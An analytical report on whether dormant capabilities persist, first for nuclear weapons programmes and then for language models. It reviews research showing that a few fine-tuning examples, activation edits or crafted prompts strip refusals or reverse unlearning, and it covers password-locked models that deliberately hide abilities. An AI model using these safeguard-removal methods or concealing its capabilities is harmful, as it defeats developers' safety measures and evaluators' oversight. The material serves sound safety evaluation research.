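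The two sociologists also looked at how the bomb spread. Soviet spies had obtained detailed information about the first American weapons, and British scientists had helped build them. The Soviet Union and Britain still took longer to make their own than the wartime American project had.

Both kinds of evidence have problems. Weapon designers had an interest in calling their skills irreplaceable, because in the 1990s their laboratories were arguing for money to preserve those skills. The Soviet and British programmes spent much of their time building reactors and plants to produce plutonium, so their slow progress is weaker evidence about design than it first appears.

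A better-known objection comes from an experiment that Livermore began in 1964. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* says the laboratory chose three young physicists for their ignorance of nuclear weapons and asked them to produce a credible design from unclassified information. They succeeded within about three years. MacKenzie and Spinardi answered that nobody had to build the design. The physicists also had some help, as the laboratory's experts told them how the experiments they proposed would have turned out. Even so, the exercise suggests that a capable beginner can get a long way on paper.

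South Africa seems to me the stronger counterexample in one respect, because its engineers actually built bombs, though simple ones, without a nuclear test or an inherited design tradition. A state that had forgotten how to design a modern missile warhead might therefore still build a crude bomb fairly soon if it had the material.

The United States has lost some know-how without disarming. Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles. When the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) set out to refurbish the warhead, it found that it no longer knew how to make Fogbank. The Government Accountability Office reported in March 2009 that NNSA had kept few records of how the material was made in the 1980s, and that almost all the staff with production expertise had retired or left. NNSA spent $69 million on the problem, and the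 refurbishment started about a year late.

An article from Los Alamos later explained why the surviving records had not been enough. The original workers had not understood everything that made their process work, so they could not have written it down. This is close to what MacKenzie and Spinardi had predicted, although it concerns manufacturing rather than design. But NNSA recovered the process within several years. It had money, an existing warhead to study and a strong reason to persist, and a state determined to rearm would probably have at least a strong reason to persist.

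### Living with the ability to rebuild

Whether know-how fades matters a great deal if states are to keep the peace by relying on their ability to rebuild nuclear weapons. Schell set out this idea in *The Abolition* (1984), writing that "factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint." The threat to rebuild would replace the threat to retaliate.

In 1995 Michael Mazarr proposed a less drastic scheme, which he called virtual nuclear arsenals. States would give up all assembled weapons but keep the components, stored apart and open to inspection. Reassembly would take days or weeks, which would rule out a launch in a moment of panic. The scheme would also rely much less on human memory than Schell's, since the parts would already exist.

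A state relying on Schell's version would have to worry about the condition of its own laboratories. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back* quotes Ford, the sceptic about measuring latency, warning that "it can be terribly hard to re-learn after a long absence". Ford accepts that the knowledge may never disappear from the world. But one country's designers might lose their skills faster than another's, and then the two countries could no longer deter each other equally with their blueprints. The obvious precaution is to keep training designers and maintaining workshops, but a suspicious neighbour would see this as preparation to rearm.

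Thomas Schelling, an economist who had shaped the theory of nuclear deterrence, thought a world without nuclear weapons would be more dangerous than its supporters expected. Schelling's *A world without nuclear weapons?* (2009) responded to a new disarmament movement that four American statesmen, including Henry Kissinger, had set off with two newspaper articles. A Marginal Revolution post of the same title (2009) reproduces the central passage. Schelling imagined a dozen or so countries with "hair-trigger mobilization plans" to rebuild their weapons, and with targets already chosen in case they needed to destroy each other's nuclear facilities first. Every crisis would be a nuclear crisis, and "the urge to preempt would dominate" because the first country to get a few weapons could coerce the rest.

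Whether Schelling or Schell is right depends on how much a short lead is worth. If a country with three bombs could force its rivals to stop rebuilding, or bomb their factories before they finished, Schelling is right and every country has to race to rebuild. If the rivals could hide or protect enough of their capacity to build their own bombs within weeks, a lead would bring little besides retaliation, and Schell's argument holds. Supporters of disarmament can add that even a race lasting weeks leaves some time for diplomacy, while missiles on alert today leave only minutes.

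The attacks on Iran offer some support for Schelling's argument. The United States and Israel bombed Iran because of what it might soon be able to build, though it had no nuclear weapons. The test is imperfect because Schelling was describing rivals who had all disarmed, while the United States has nuclear weapons and Israel is widely believed to have them. Still, governments have now shown that they are willing to attack the means of building a bomb.

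### What decays and what persists

Highly enriched uranium outlasts everything else in a nuclear programme. It stays usable on any timescale that matters to governments, and South Africa's stock could still be used to make bombs decades after the country dismantled its last one. Outsiders have lost track of Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which has created a lot of uncertainty that remains unresolved.

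Teams break up much sooner. Iraq's team lost much of its ability within twelve years, and the NNSA lost the skill of making the warhead material Fogbank in roughly two decades. The loss is gradual and mostly invisible from outside, so a rival may keep fearing an ability that has largely gone. The loss stops if somebody pays the scientists to stay. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) treats lasting disarmament as the "unmaking" of a whole system of materials, skills and institutions, with the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of it.

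Equipment falls somewhere in between. Bombs and inspectors can destroy it in days, and idle machines deteriorate without maintenance. A country that makes its own equipment, as Iran does with centrifuges, mainly needs money and time to replace it. Libya, which had to buy from abroad, would also have needed another supplier.

Documents last as long as someone keeps them, but their usefulness depends on who reads them. Obeidi's drawings would have saved an experienced centrifuge team a lot of work. Libya had bomb-design papers but nobody who could assess them.

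People will not forget that a nuclear bomb can work. The physicists of the 1940s had to commit enormous resources before they could be sure of that.

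## Does safety fine-tuning remove a capability or only restrain its use?

Safety fine-tuning changes a language model's weights, but it mainly affects which answers the model gives and removes little of what it knows. The remaining knowledge does not fade over time, because the weights stay the same until somebody changes them again. Iraq's nuclear engineers, by contrast, lost much of their skill within twelve years of the end of their programme.

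A language model writes by giving every possible next word, or piece of a word, a probability, picking one, and repeating. After pretraining, these probabilities reflect the text it learned from, so it tends to answer a question about a pathogen with whatever that text contained. For safety fine-tuning, the developer pairs harmful requests with refusals and adjusts the weights until a refusal is the most likely reply. In a common variant, people or another model compare several replies to the same request, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Both methods require the model only to refuse reliably, not to lose the facts behind the dangerous answer, and the developer usually wants to keep most of the underlying biology or programming knowledge for legitimate users.

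### How little it took to undo refusals

Early experiments showed that further training could easily reverse safety fine-tuning. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, a small open-weight model from Meta. They compiled 330 harmful requests covering 11 kinds of use that the two companies prohibited, and had the more capable GPT-4 rate the replies.

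GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies initially received the worst safety rating on 1.8 percent of the requests. Fine-tuning the model on ten examples cost less than 20 cents and raised that rate to 88.8 percent. Llama's rate rose from 0.3 percent to 50 percent with ten examples and to 80 percent with a hundred. The developers had used thousands or even millions of examples to make the models safe.

The test requests did not overlap with the training examples, so the models had not just memorised a few bad answers. Ten examples could not have taught a model about 11 kinds of misuse, so most of the knowledge must already have been there. The ratings do not show whether the answers would have worked, because GPT-4 was judging whether they broke the companies' rules.

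Customers could also weaken refusals by accident. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the models on ordinary, harmless data, the share of worst-rated replies rose from 5.5 to 31.8 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3 to 16.1 percent for Llama. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* reports that another group needed roughly a hundred examples to remove refusals. People who have a model's weights can also edit them directly to remove refusals, although *Guardrails Under Test*, from CTC at West Point, calls the outcome uncertain for the largest models.

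### A thin layer over intact abilities

*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) looks inside models to see why fine-tuning is so easy to reverse. The researchers used very small models and artificial tasks so that they would know exactly what each model had learned. In one experiment, they trained a model to count how often a certain letter appeared in a string, then fine-tuned it to count a different letter. The model often stopped giving the right count for the first letter, but the researchers could still read that count from its internal calculations. In some cases, they restored the old ability by switching off 5 to 15 of the network's units, which they took to be the "wrapper" over it.

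They then tested models that wrote simple children's stories, a task closer to ordinary language. They fine-tuned these models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. For comparison, they also trained a model that had seen no stories with twists during pretraining. Two of the fine-tuned models and the comparison model all started with twists in 12 percent of their stories. Partway through the retraining, the two fine-tuned models had reached 69 and 81 percent, while the comparison model was at 44 percent. The comparison model had caught up by the end.

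The head start directly measures latent capacity. These models had looked equally unable to write twists, but some needed much less training to do it. The comparison model had never learned the skill, yet it also succeeded eventually, which shows that its lack of earlier training only delayed it. However, Jain and colleagues' models were tiny, and in some of their experiments heavier fine-tuning did alter the underlying ability. Their results explain what Qi and colleagues saw in larger models, but do not prove that the same happens in every model.

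### Password-locked models and the problem of proving absence

When a model fails at a dangerous task, its developer needs to know whether the ability is missing or hidden. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by hiding abilities on purpose. They trained models to do a task well only when the request contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the full ability without the password. The tasks included programming, mathematics, finding mistakes in code, and multiple-choice exams.

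On tasks that required long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, while multiple-choice exams needed a few hundred demonstrations. Demonstrations from one subject also tended to unlock others, even when the researchers had locked each subject with a different password.

Recovery was less reliable without good demonstrations. When Greenblatt and colleagues used demonstrations from a weaker model, performance often stayed well below the hidden level, no matter how many they used. They also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own attempts and training rewards the correct ones. This recovered most of the programming ability, but worked badly in mathematics when almost none of the locked model's attempts were correct.

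Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model exhibits a capability if it performs well on a representative set of requests, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would make it perform well. One success therefore proves that the model possesses the capability, but a failure may only mean that the testers did not find the right prompt. Testers can't try every prompt, so they can't establish by prompting alone that a capability is absent.

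Fine-tuning gives better evidence. If training on good demonstrations quickly revives hidden abilities, and a model doesn't improve after the same training, it probably lacks the ability. But testers may have no good demonstrations for a task that no human expert can do. The locks in these experiments were also simple and added by the researchers, and an ability hidden for some other reason might be harder to bring out.

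Testers can also mistake a newly learned ability for a hidden one, because enough training may teach a model an ability it never had. To check, they can give the same training to a model known to lack the ability, as Jain and colleagues did, and see which model learns faster.

### What restoring willingness can and cannot add

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues at the research group FAR.AI removed the refusals from Llama and Qwen models ranging from half a billion to 405 billion weights, and measured knowledge and willingness separately (*The Safety Gap Toolkit*, 2025). They measured knowledge with nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions that were related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons but harmless in themselves, and willingness by the share of openly dangerous requests each model complied with. Removing the refusals barely changed the knowledge scores, but compliance rose from less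 than 5 percent in most of the original Llama models to as much as 95 percent.

Dombrowski and colleagues multiply the two figures to estimate a model's effective dangerous capability:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy on the knowledge test × rate of compliance

Compliance cannot go above 100 percent, so the product of compliance and accuracy cannot exceed the model's accuracy. A model that knows little remains a poor source of help even if it answers everything. Accuracy on the biology questions ranged from around 55 percent for the smallest Llama model to approximately 85 percent for the largest, so removing refusals made more difference in the larger models. The original models looked about equally safe at every size because the larger ones knew more but still refused, so a test with the refusals in place would not have shown this difference.

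The estimate is rough because guessing among four options would already give a score of about 25 percent, and the formula assumes that a model is as accurate on dangerous questions as on harmless ones. Removing refusals by fine-tuning also lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller drops in the larger models. Another of the group's methods avoided this loss.

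### OpenAI's worst-case test

Developers releasing open-weight models had typically reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests, although anyone who downloaded it could retrain it. Before OpenAI released its two gpt-oss models in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make the larger one. They assumed the attacker had strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They then trained the model as such an attacker might, using OpenAI's training methods.

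"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" describes how OpenAI researchers trained gpt-oss to refuse almost no unsafe requests while preserving its general abilities. They also trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and compared it with other open-weight models and with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had already rated o3 below its "High" capability level, which a model reaches in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

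Retraining raised the biology scores substantially. On one set of written questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model beat the human expert baseline. The retrained model was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at that weakness. On the company's own biology tests, it beat o3 once, by one point, and did worse on the rest. On tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it scored about the same as o3 and roughly three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model from China.

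Training hardly changed the cybersecurity scores. The released model had never refused any of the cyber tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Its results on professional-level hacking puzzles improved only slightly, within the margin of error. In simulated computer networks, every model tested failed every task without hints. Most of the failures had little to do with cybersecurity. The model managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up on promising approaches.

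The contrast shows that losing refusals only gives a user access to what the model already knows. Any improvement beyond that has to come from new training or tools. Some of the gain in biology did come from these sources, because the researchers had also trained the model to use a web browser better. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might go further with more data and better tools, or by training the model on hazardous documents that OpenAI had left out. Their "worst case" is therefore an estimate of the limit, and a determined attacker might exceed it.

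According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the results informed the release by addressing two questions. The first was whether an attacker could raise the model to the High level in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even robust fine-tuning had not raised it to that level. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. On most of the tests, another open-weight model already scored the same or nearly the same.

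OpenAI was evaluating a model that it wanted to release, although SecureBio and other outside groups gave feedback. The comparison with rivals probably overstates what gpt-oss added, because the researchers did not give the other models the same hostile training. A bigger problem is that a series of small advances could take open-weight models to the High level without any single release standing out, as Wallace and colleagues themselves warn. They therefore want developers to consider a model's absolute risk as well as what it adds.

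### Open-weight models in 2026

The ceiling OpenAI measured was for a model from August 2025, and open-weight models have become much more capable since then. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government testing centre CAISI, examined a Chinese model that was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out that June. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests. But it refused none of ten tasks that asked for working attacks on software flaws in wording that did not sound malicious. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

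CAISI calls these results a lower bound on misuse because its testers relied on prompts, whereas people with the weights can remove the refusals. It did not test a version without refusals, so its report can't show how much more that version would help with biology. Removing refusals would probably add little for the software attacks, because the model already complied with those requests.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) similarly reports that safeguards barely hindered its tests of GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. The two models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that a third Chinese model's safeguards also did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations.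 Undoing safety fine-tuning still cannot raise these models' performance beyond what their knowledge allows, but they have considerably more knowledge than gpt-oss did.

### Safeguards outside the weights

Developers of closed models can reply that refusal training is only one of their defences. They also have safeguards around the model, such as filters, monitoring and bans. AISI points out that these work only while the developer controls access.

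The difference affects how to read published test scores. CAISI tested several leading American models with their system safeguards switched off, because it wanted to measure the most they could do. The public gets these models with the safeguards on. An open-weight model's scores are a better guide to what its users can get, because users can run it without such safeguards.

Qi and colleagues attacked GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, so keeping the weights private is not enough if customers can change the model. A developer that runs such a service can add safety examples to the customer's data. When the researchers added 100, the share of replies given the worst rating after fine-tuning fell from 91.8 to 23 percent. That was still far above the 1.8 percent measured before fine-tuning, but the developer could also screen the data, test the resulting model or close the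 service.

The reply is convincing where ordinary users are concerned, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers may be able to study open-weight models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, so one developer's release can weaken another's defences. The outer safeguards also leave the capability in the model, and a thief who copied the weights would escape those safeguards and have only the refusals to remove. Any protection that still works after the weights are stolen has to be built into them. For this reason, some researchers are trying to make refusals harder to train away, and others, including Proud and Fram, have tried to remove the knowledge itself.

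## Does machine unlearning delete knowledge or hide it?

Machine unlearning is meant to remove knowledge from a trained model, so that someone who disables the model's refusals still can't get that knowledge from it. The surest way to do this would be to train a new model from scratch without the unwanted material, but that would cost about as much as training the first. Unlearning methods instead adjust the existing weights, in the hope that the model will behave like one trained without that material.

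Unlearning methods have so far mostly fallen short of deleting knowledge. In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey of research up to mid-2026, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) distinguish three depths of removal. A method may only stop the model from expressing the knowledge, it may also weaken the model's internal traces of it, or it may leave a model equivalent to one that never saw the material. They call the last true forgetting and conclude that none of the families of methods they reviewed achieves it. Researchers still disagree about how much knowledge survives, because a test meant to recover knowledge can also teach it to the model.

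### How the methods work

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce a number called the loss, which measures how far the model is from doing what the developer wants. For unlearning, the developer prepares two collections of text. The forget set represents what the model should lose, and the retain set represents what it should keep. The loss usually has one term for each:

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

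The forget loss falls as the model gets worse on the forget set. The retain loss rises if the model drifts from its old performance on everything else. The developer chooses the number α, and a larger value protects other abilities better but makes the unlearning weaker. Methods differ mostly in their forget loss.

Gradient ascent is the simplest. In ordinary training, the loss is high when the model gives a low probability to the text in front of it. Gradient ascent reverses the sign, so training makes the text in the forget set less and less likely:

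forget loss = −(ordinary training loss on the forget set)

Researchers call the method gradient difference when they combine it with a retain term. Its weakness is that it has no natural stopping point. A probability can always get closer to zero, so training keeps lowering the probability of the unwanted answers long after the model has stopped giving them. The model may then start writing nonsense, which is called catastrophic collapse.

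*Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) proposes a replacement, usually shortened to NPO. It treats every answer in the forget set as an example of a bad answer, and compares the probability that the model gives it now with the probability that the original model gave it. If r is the new probability divided by the original one, then

forget loss = (2/β) × average of log(1 + r^β)

where β is a positive number that the developer chooses. The strength of the push against an answer is 2r^β/(1 + r^β). At the start r is 1, so the push is also 1, the same as in gradient ascent. As the answer becomes less likely, r falls towards zero and the push fades with it. The loss itself can never go below zero, and *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) credits this floor with making the method more stable. If β is very close to zero, the push hardly fades and NPO turns back into gradient ascent.

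Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, works inside the network. As a model reads a text, each layer turns it into a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. RMU trains the model to produce large, meaningless activations when it reads hazardous text and to leave its activations for harmless text as they were:

forget loss = average of ‖new activations − c × u‖²

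retain loss = average of ‖new activations − original activations‖²

Here u is a random direction fixed throughout training, c sets the target size of the scrambled activations, and ‖ ‖² is a squared distance. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) developed the method in *The WMDP Benchmark* after finding that later layers process such large activations poorly.

These formulas reward the model for making an answer unlikely or for scrambling a step in producing it. None of them measures how much information the weights contain, so training can satisfy them by blocking access to a fact, which may take a smaller change than erasing the fact. Shankar and colleagues similarly argue that gradient ascent moves the weights along a new path instead of reversing the original training, and leaves most of the underlying representations intact.

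### WMDP, a proxy for hazardous knowledge

Li and colleagues also created the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, the test that most of this research uses. The conference version of the paper, *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), describes 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security.

Publishing a list of dangerous questions would help attackers. The experts who wrote the test therefore asked about knowledge that leads to, is closely related to or forms part of dangerous knowledge, and other experts checked the questions for sensitive material. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon. A high score is weaker evidence that a model could help, because it may know many facts and still be unable to combine them into a plan.

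RMU did well on this test. Unlearning cut the share of biology questions that Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model with 7 billion weights, answered correctly from 63.7 to 31.2 percent. Guessing among four options would give 25 percent. The model's score on MMLU, a general exam covering 57 subjects, fell only from 58.1 to 57.1 percent. Yi-34B, which is almost five times as large, dropped from 75.3 to 30.7 percent on the biology questions and lost two points on MMLU. Three older methods that Li and colleagues tried on Zephyr left more of the hazardous knowledge in place and did more damage to the model's other abilities.

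These scores measure how a model answers questions asked in the usual way. Li and colleagues mainly had closed models in mind, where the developer would unlearn the material before release and customers would never have access to the weights. For an open-weight or stolen model, the scores don't show whether the knowledge has been deleted or only hidden. *K-Bench* (2026) criticizes the standard unlearning benchmarks, including WMDP, more broadly because they test only one kind of output and count unlearning as successful once that output no longer reveals the knowledge.

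### Giving back some of the facts

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, set out to test the weights directly. They start from a strict definition of removal. Suppose a model knows that the World Health Organization dates from 1948. If unlearning has really removed this fact, the weights should look no different from those of a model that had learned 1949 and then gone through the same unlearning. In the language of information theory,

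I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where θ stands for the original weights, U(θ) for the weights after unlearning and Y for the correct answer. The symbol I, for mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A value of zero means that even a perfect reader of the weights could do no better than guess.

Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it by trying to recover the facts. They start with facts that can't be inferred from one another. For example, knowing that Juan Carlos I became king of Spain in 1975 doesn't help anyone work out that Pac-Man came out in 1980. They apply an unlearning method to all the facts, then divide them at random into five groups of 157. Finally, they retrain the model on four of the groups (628 facts) and test it on the remaining 157.

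The retraining cannot have taught the model the held-out facts, since nothing in the 628 implies them, but it can undo a general habit of avoiding such questions or answering them badly. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, a post about this kind of test, describes the retraining as making the model "try" to answer. If the facts are gone, the score should stay low even after retraining. A higher score means the facts must still have been in the weights, since the answers have no other possible source.

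Ordinary relearning attacks do not distinguish deleted knowledge from hidden knowledge as well. If researchers retrain a model on the facts it lost and it can then state them correctly, it may have learned them again rather than recovered hidden knowledge.

Deeb and Roger worked mainly with Llama 3 8B and tested gradient difference, RMU and a method that trains the model on wrong answers. The facts came from three sources: dates of twentieth-century events, general exam questions, and a version of WMDP without questions that overlapped or tested skills. They counted only unlearning that lowered the model's accuracy on material it should keep by at most 5 percent. In every case, retraining brought accuracy on the held-out facts close to its original level.

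The abstract sums this up as recovering "88% of the pre-unlearning accuracy". The figure is a ratio:

recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining) ÷ (accuracy of the original model after the same retraining)

Both accuracies refer to the held-out facts. If the original model gets 100 of the 157 held-out questions right, a recovery rate of 88 percent means that the unlearned model gets 88 right, or 56 percent of the whole set. Every method had a recovery rate of at least 88 percent on the real-world facts. This rate somewhat overstates how much knowledge survived, because a model that had lost all of it would still guess about 39 answers correctly, giving a recovery rate of 39 percent in this example. Even allowing for guesses, most of the knowledge had clearly survived.

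Two checks make the test more credible. In the first, Deeb and Roger invented people with random birth years and retrained a model that had never seen them. Its accuracy on the held-out birth years reached at most 31.2 percent, not far above guessing, so the retraining had taught it very little. In the second, they built a model whose knowledge they knew was hidden. They trained only the first half of the network's layers to store the birth years, then changed only the second half to unlearn them. Accuracy on the birth years to be forgotten dropped to 35 percent, and retraining quickly brought it back to 83 percent.

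Deeb and Roger also found evidence in favour of unlearning when they taught a model the invented birthdays by fine-tuning and then removed them in the usual way. Recovery rates were below 35 percent for gradient difference and training on wrong answers, though they stayed high for RMU, so the first two methods may really have removed most of the birthdays. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts superficially, which makes them easier to remove than facts from pretraining. If so, experiments that unlearn invented facts taught by fine-tuning will make unlearning look more reliable than it is for dangerous knowledge, which a model normally picks up in pretraining.

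The test has gaps. Deeb and Roger compared their results with a model that had never learned the facts only for the birthdays. They had no such model for real events and WMDP, so they relied on careful selection to keep the facts independent. A failed recovery would not prove removal either, since a method could hide each fact in a different part of the network, where retraining on other facts would not reach it. The test also doesn't work for a skill such as programming, because nobody can divide a skill into parts so that learning one doesn't help with the others.

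### Cheaper recoveries

Two other papers reached much the same conclusion with less training. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) showed that training on small, loosely related sets of data could "jog" a model's memory of what it had supposedly unlearned. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) tested Zephyr-7B on biology questions, where it scored 64.4 percent before unlearning with RMU and 29.9 percent afterward. Training the unlearned model on ten examples unrelated to those questions raised its score to 61.6 percent.

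Łucki and colleagues gave the same treatment to a copy of the model that they had only trained to refuse hazardous questions. Its score rose from 27.9 to 57.0 percent, so RMU had held up no better than refusal training. A copy treated with NPO recovered less, from 29.5 to 52.7 percent, but NPO had also lowered the model's general exam score by six points. They also restored the RMU model's full biology score without changing any weights, by suppressing certain patterns in its activations, which is hard to explain unless the weights still held the answers.

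*Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that, in tests of several variants of RMU, unrelated examples failed to restore the removed knowledge, but a small number of examples close to the removed material restored it fully. Someone without any relevant material may therefore find it harder to restore knowledge in some unlearned models than Łucki and colleagues' results suggest.

Compression, which stores a model's weights in fewer digits to save memory, can also partly reverse unlearning. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) explains that unlearning's changes to the weights may be too small to survive the rounding. In *Does routine compression undo LLM unlearning*, compression made the lost answers more probable, but the model still didn't write them.

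### Recognising an answer and relearning a skill

In one experiment from their November 2026 study of harmless stand-ins, Proud and Fram trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, a Chinese open-weight model, to refuse geography questions and to name a plausible wrong place if someone removed the refusals. Both copies refused all 159 test questions, which included "What is the capital of Canada?"

Proud and Fram then had a much smaller model suggest possible answers, and asked the two copies a yes-or-no question about each one. When the true answer was among the suggestions, the copies picked it 90.8 percent of the time on average without any retraining, compared with 96.2 percent for the original Qwen3-8B. These two figures suggest that the training had hidden nearly all of the knowledge rather than removing it.

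A control makes the result less impressive. Across all 159 questions, including those where the true answer was missing from the list, the copies chose correctly 83.7 percent of the time, while the small model's own most common suggestion was right 85.2 percent of the time. Anyone who wanted the answers could therefore have asked only the small model. On easy questions, the small model may also have offered few real alternatives, which would inflate the 90.8 percent figure. Proud and Fram had also used some of the facts while planning the experiment. The result still shows that a model can refuse a question yet recognise the answer, but it is weak evidence that an attacker could extract facts they didn't already have.

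RMU, which tries to disrupt the knowledge instead of adding refusals, produced a similar split between tests. Proud and Fram tested 24 configurations of it on geography facts in two Qwen models. The eight that altered a layer deep in the network cut the models' accuracy at ranking the right completion first to between 47 and 60 percent. When asked yes-or-no questions, the same models identified the true answer for every fact tested. All 24 configurations also damaged other abilities beyond the study's limit.

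To test a skill, they tried to remove Perl, a programming language, from Qwen3-8B while keeping two other languages, Python and Bash. They ran the programs the model wrote to check whether they worked. When they applied RMU to all 36 layers, the model got worse slowly and then collapsed. In one closely monitored run, the share of Perl problems it solved fell from 45.5 to 11.4 percent within six training steps. A developer would have very little room to stop after removing Perl but before damaging the other languages. Ten further runs used an automatic stopping rule, and in eight of them the edit damaged Bash before it reached the target for Perl.

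Editing a single layer did less collateral damage, and all five single-layer runs reached the target within the limits on that damage. Proud and Fram then retrained the five models on just 8 examples each, and every model regained at least half of the performance it had lost.

The models had to lose only a little over half of their original Perl performance, so they could still write some working Perl before the retraining began. The experiment also lacked a comparison model that had never learned Perl. Even so, 8 examples are far too few to teach anyone Perl, so most of the recovered ability must have been there already. This fits Greenblatt and colleagues' finding that a few good demonstrations were often enough to restore abilities they had hidden on purpose.

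A more precise method might first find the weights that hold a fact and then change only those. Proud and Fram tried four ways of doing this, and none clearly beat edits made without first locating the fact. One of the four lowered accuracy on questions about film directors from 90 percent to between 66 and 70 percent before it began to damage the model's knowledge of other films. Plain RMU lowered accuracy by about 70 points, but they had not checked it for side effects at that large a drop.

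Proud and Fram conclude that unlearning a finished model "cannot carry an open-weight safety case on its own today". The study used small models and harmless topics, so it can't show how well the same methods would work on weapons-related knowledge in a leading model, though it gives developers little reason to expect better results.

### How much of the recovery is genuine?

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, argue that the usual tests can make unlearning look either worse or better than it is. One reason is that an attack may teach the model during the test. Phi-1.5, a small model, came out before TOFU, a benchmark about fictitious authors, so it had never encountered those authors. After the researchers trained it on questions about some of them, it scored much better on questions about the others, evidently because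 the questions shared patterns that helped it guess. If an unlearned model had improved this way, an experimenter could easily have mistaken the improvement for recovered knowledge.

Even a prompt can supply information that a model lacks. Łucki and colleagues found a string of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) that raised the RMU model's biology score from 29.9 to 53.9 percent when they put it before each question. Feng and colleagues calculate that such a string can carry about 1,500 bits of information, and that the correct answers it produced would take about 1,430 bits to write down. In principle, then, the string itself could have supplied the answers. The gain also depended on the form of the test. The model scored 53.9 percent when it picked a letter from A to D, but 26.3 percent when it had to write out the answer.

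The first objection is weaker against Deeb and Roger's test, because they chose facts where knowing some does not help a model answer questions about the others. The second objection still applies, since they also scored their models on multiple-choice questions.

*Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a small independent project from 2026, looked at what models write after an apparent recovery. It covered six unlearned versions of an 8-billion-weight Llama model. Suppressing a pattern in the activations of the RMU version raised its WMDP biology score from 28.0 to 53.9 percent, and a variant of RMU improved by a similar amount. The author then read these two models' responses to questions they got right only after the suppression. Only 40 percent of the RMU model's answers and 47 percent of the variant's had supporting reasoning. In the rest, the model contradicted itself, wrote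 incoherent text or gave no support for its choice.

A control from the same project weakens that finding. Among questions that the two models answered correctly both before and after the intervention, only 60 to 63 percent of the answers were genuine by the same standard. Much of the incoherence therefore came from damage done by the unlearning rather than from the recovery. The samples were small, and judging which answers were genuine was partly subjective. If the percentages are roughly right, benchmark scores exaggerate recovery considerably, but a model that had lost the knowledge should not have been able to give sound reasons for a large share of its recovered answers.

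The project also found a case where the score rose for a reason unrelated to hidden knowledge. Fine-tuning the gradient difference version raised its biology score from 26.4 to 54.1 percent, but also raised its general exam score from 24.9 to 54.7 percent. Unlearning had damaged this model so badly that its answers on both tests were no better than guesses, and fine-tuning repaired it. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes another collapsed model that retraining partly repaired without specifically restoring the targeted knowledge.

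Other errors make unlearning look more effective than it is. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) tested unlearned models with reworded questions. Of the models made with gradient ascent, NPO or one similar method, 77 to 87 percent retained the facts, because training had suppressed answers only to the phrasings it used. Many of them would have passed a test that repeated those phrasings.

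Testing a model at the wrong numerical precision could hide either a failed removal or a failed recovery. Researchers often train a model with more digits per weight than the released version has, and Proud and Fram found that rounding can erase very small changes. In their gentlest relearning attack on Perl, 82 percent of the apparent recovery vanished when they tested the model in the usual release format. Stronger attacks kept nearly all of their gains, so rounding is no defence against them.

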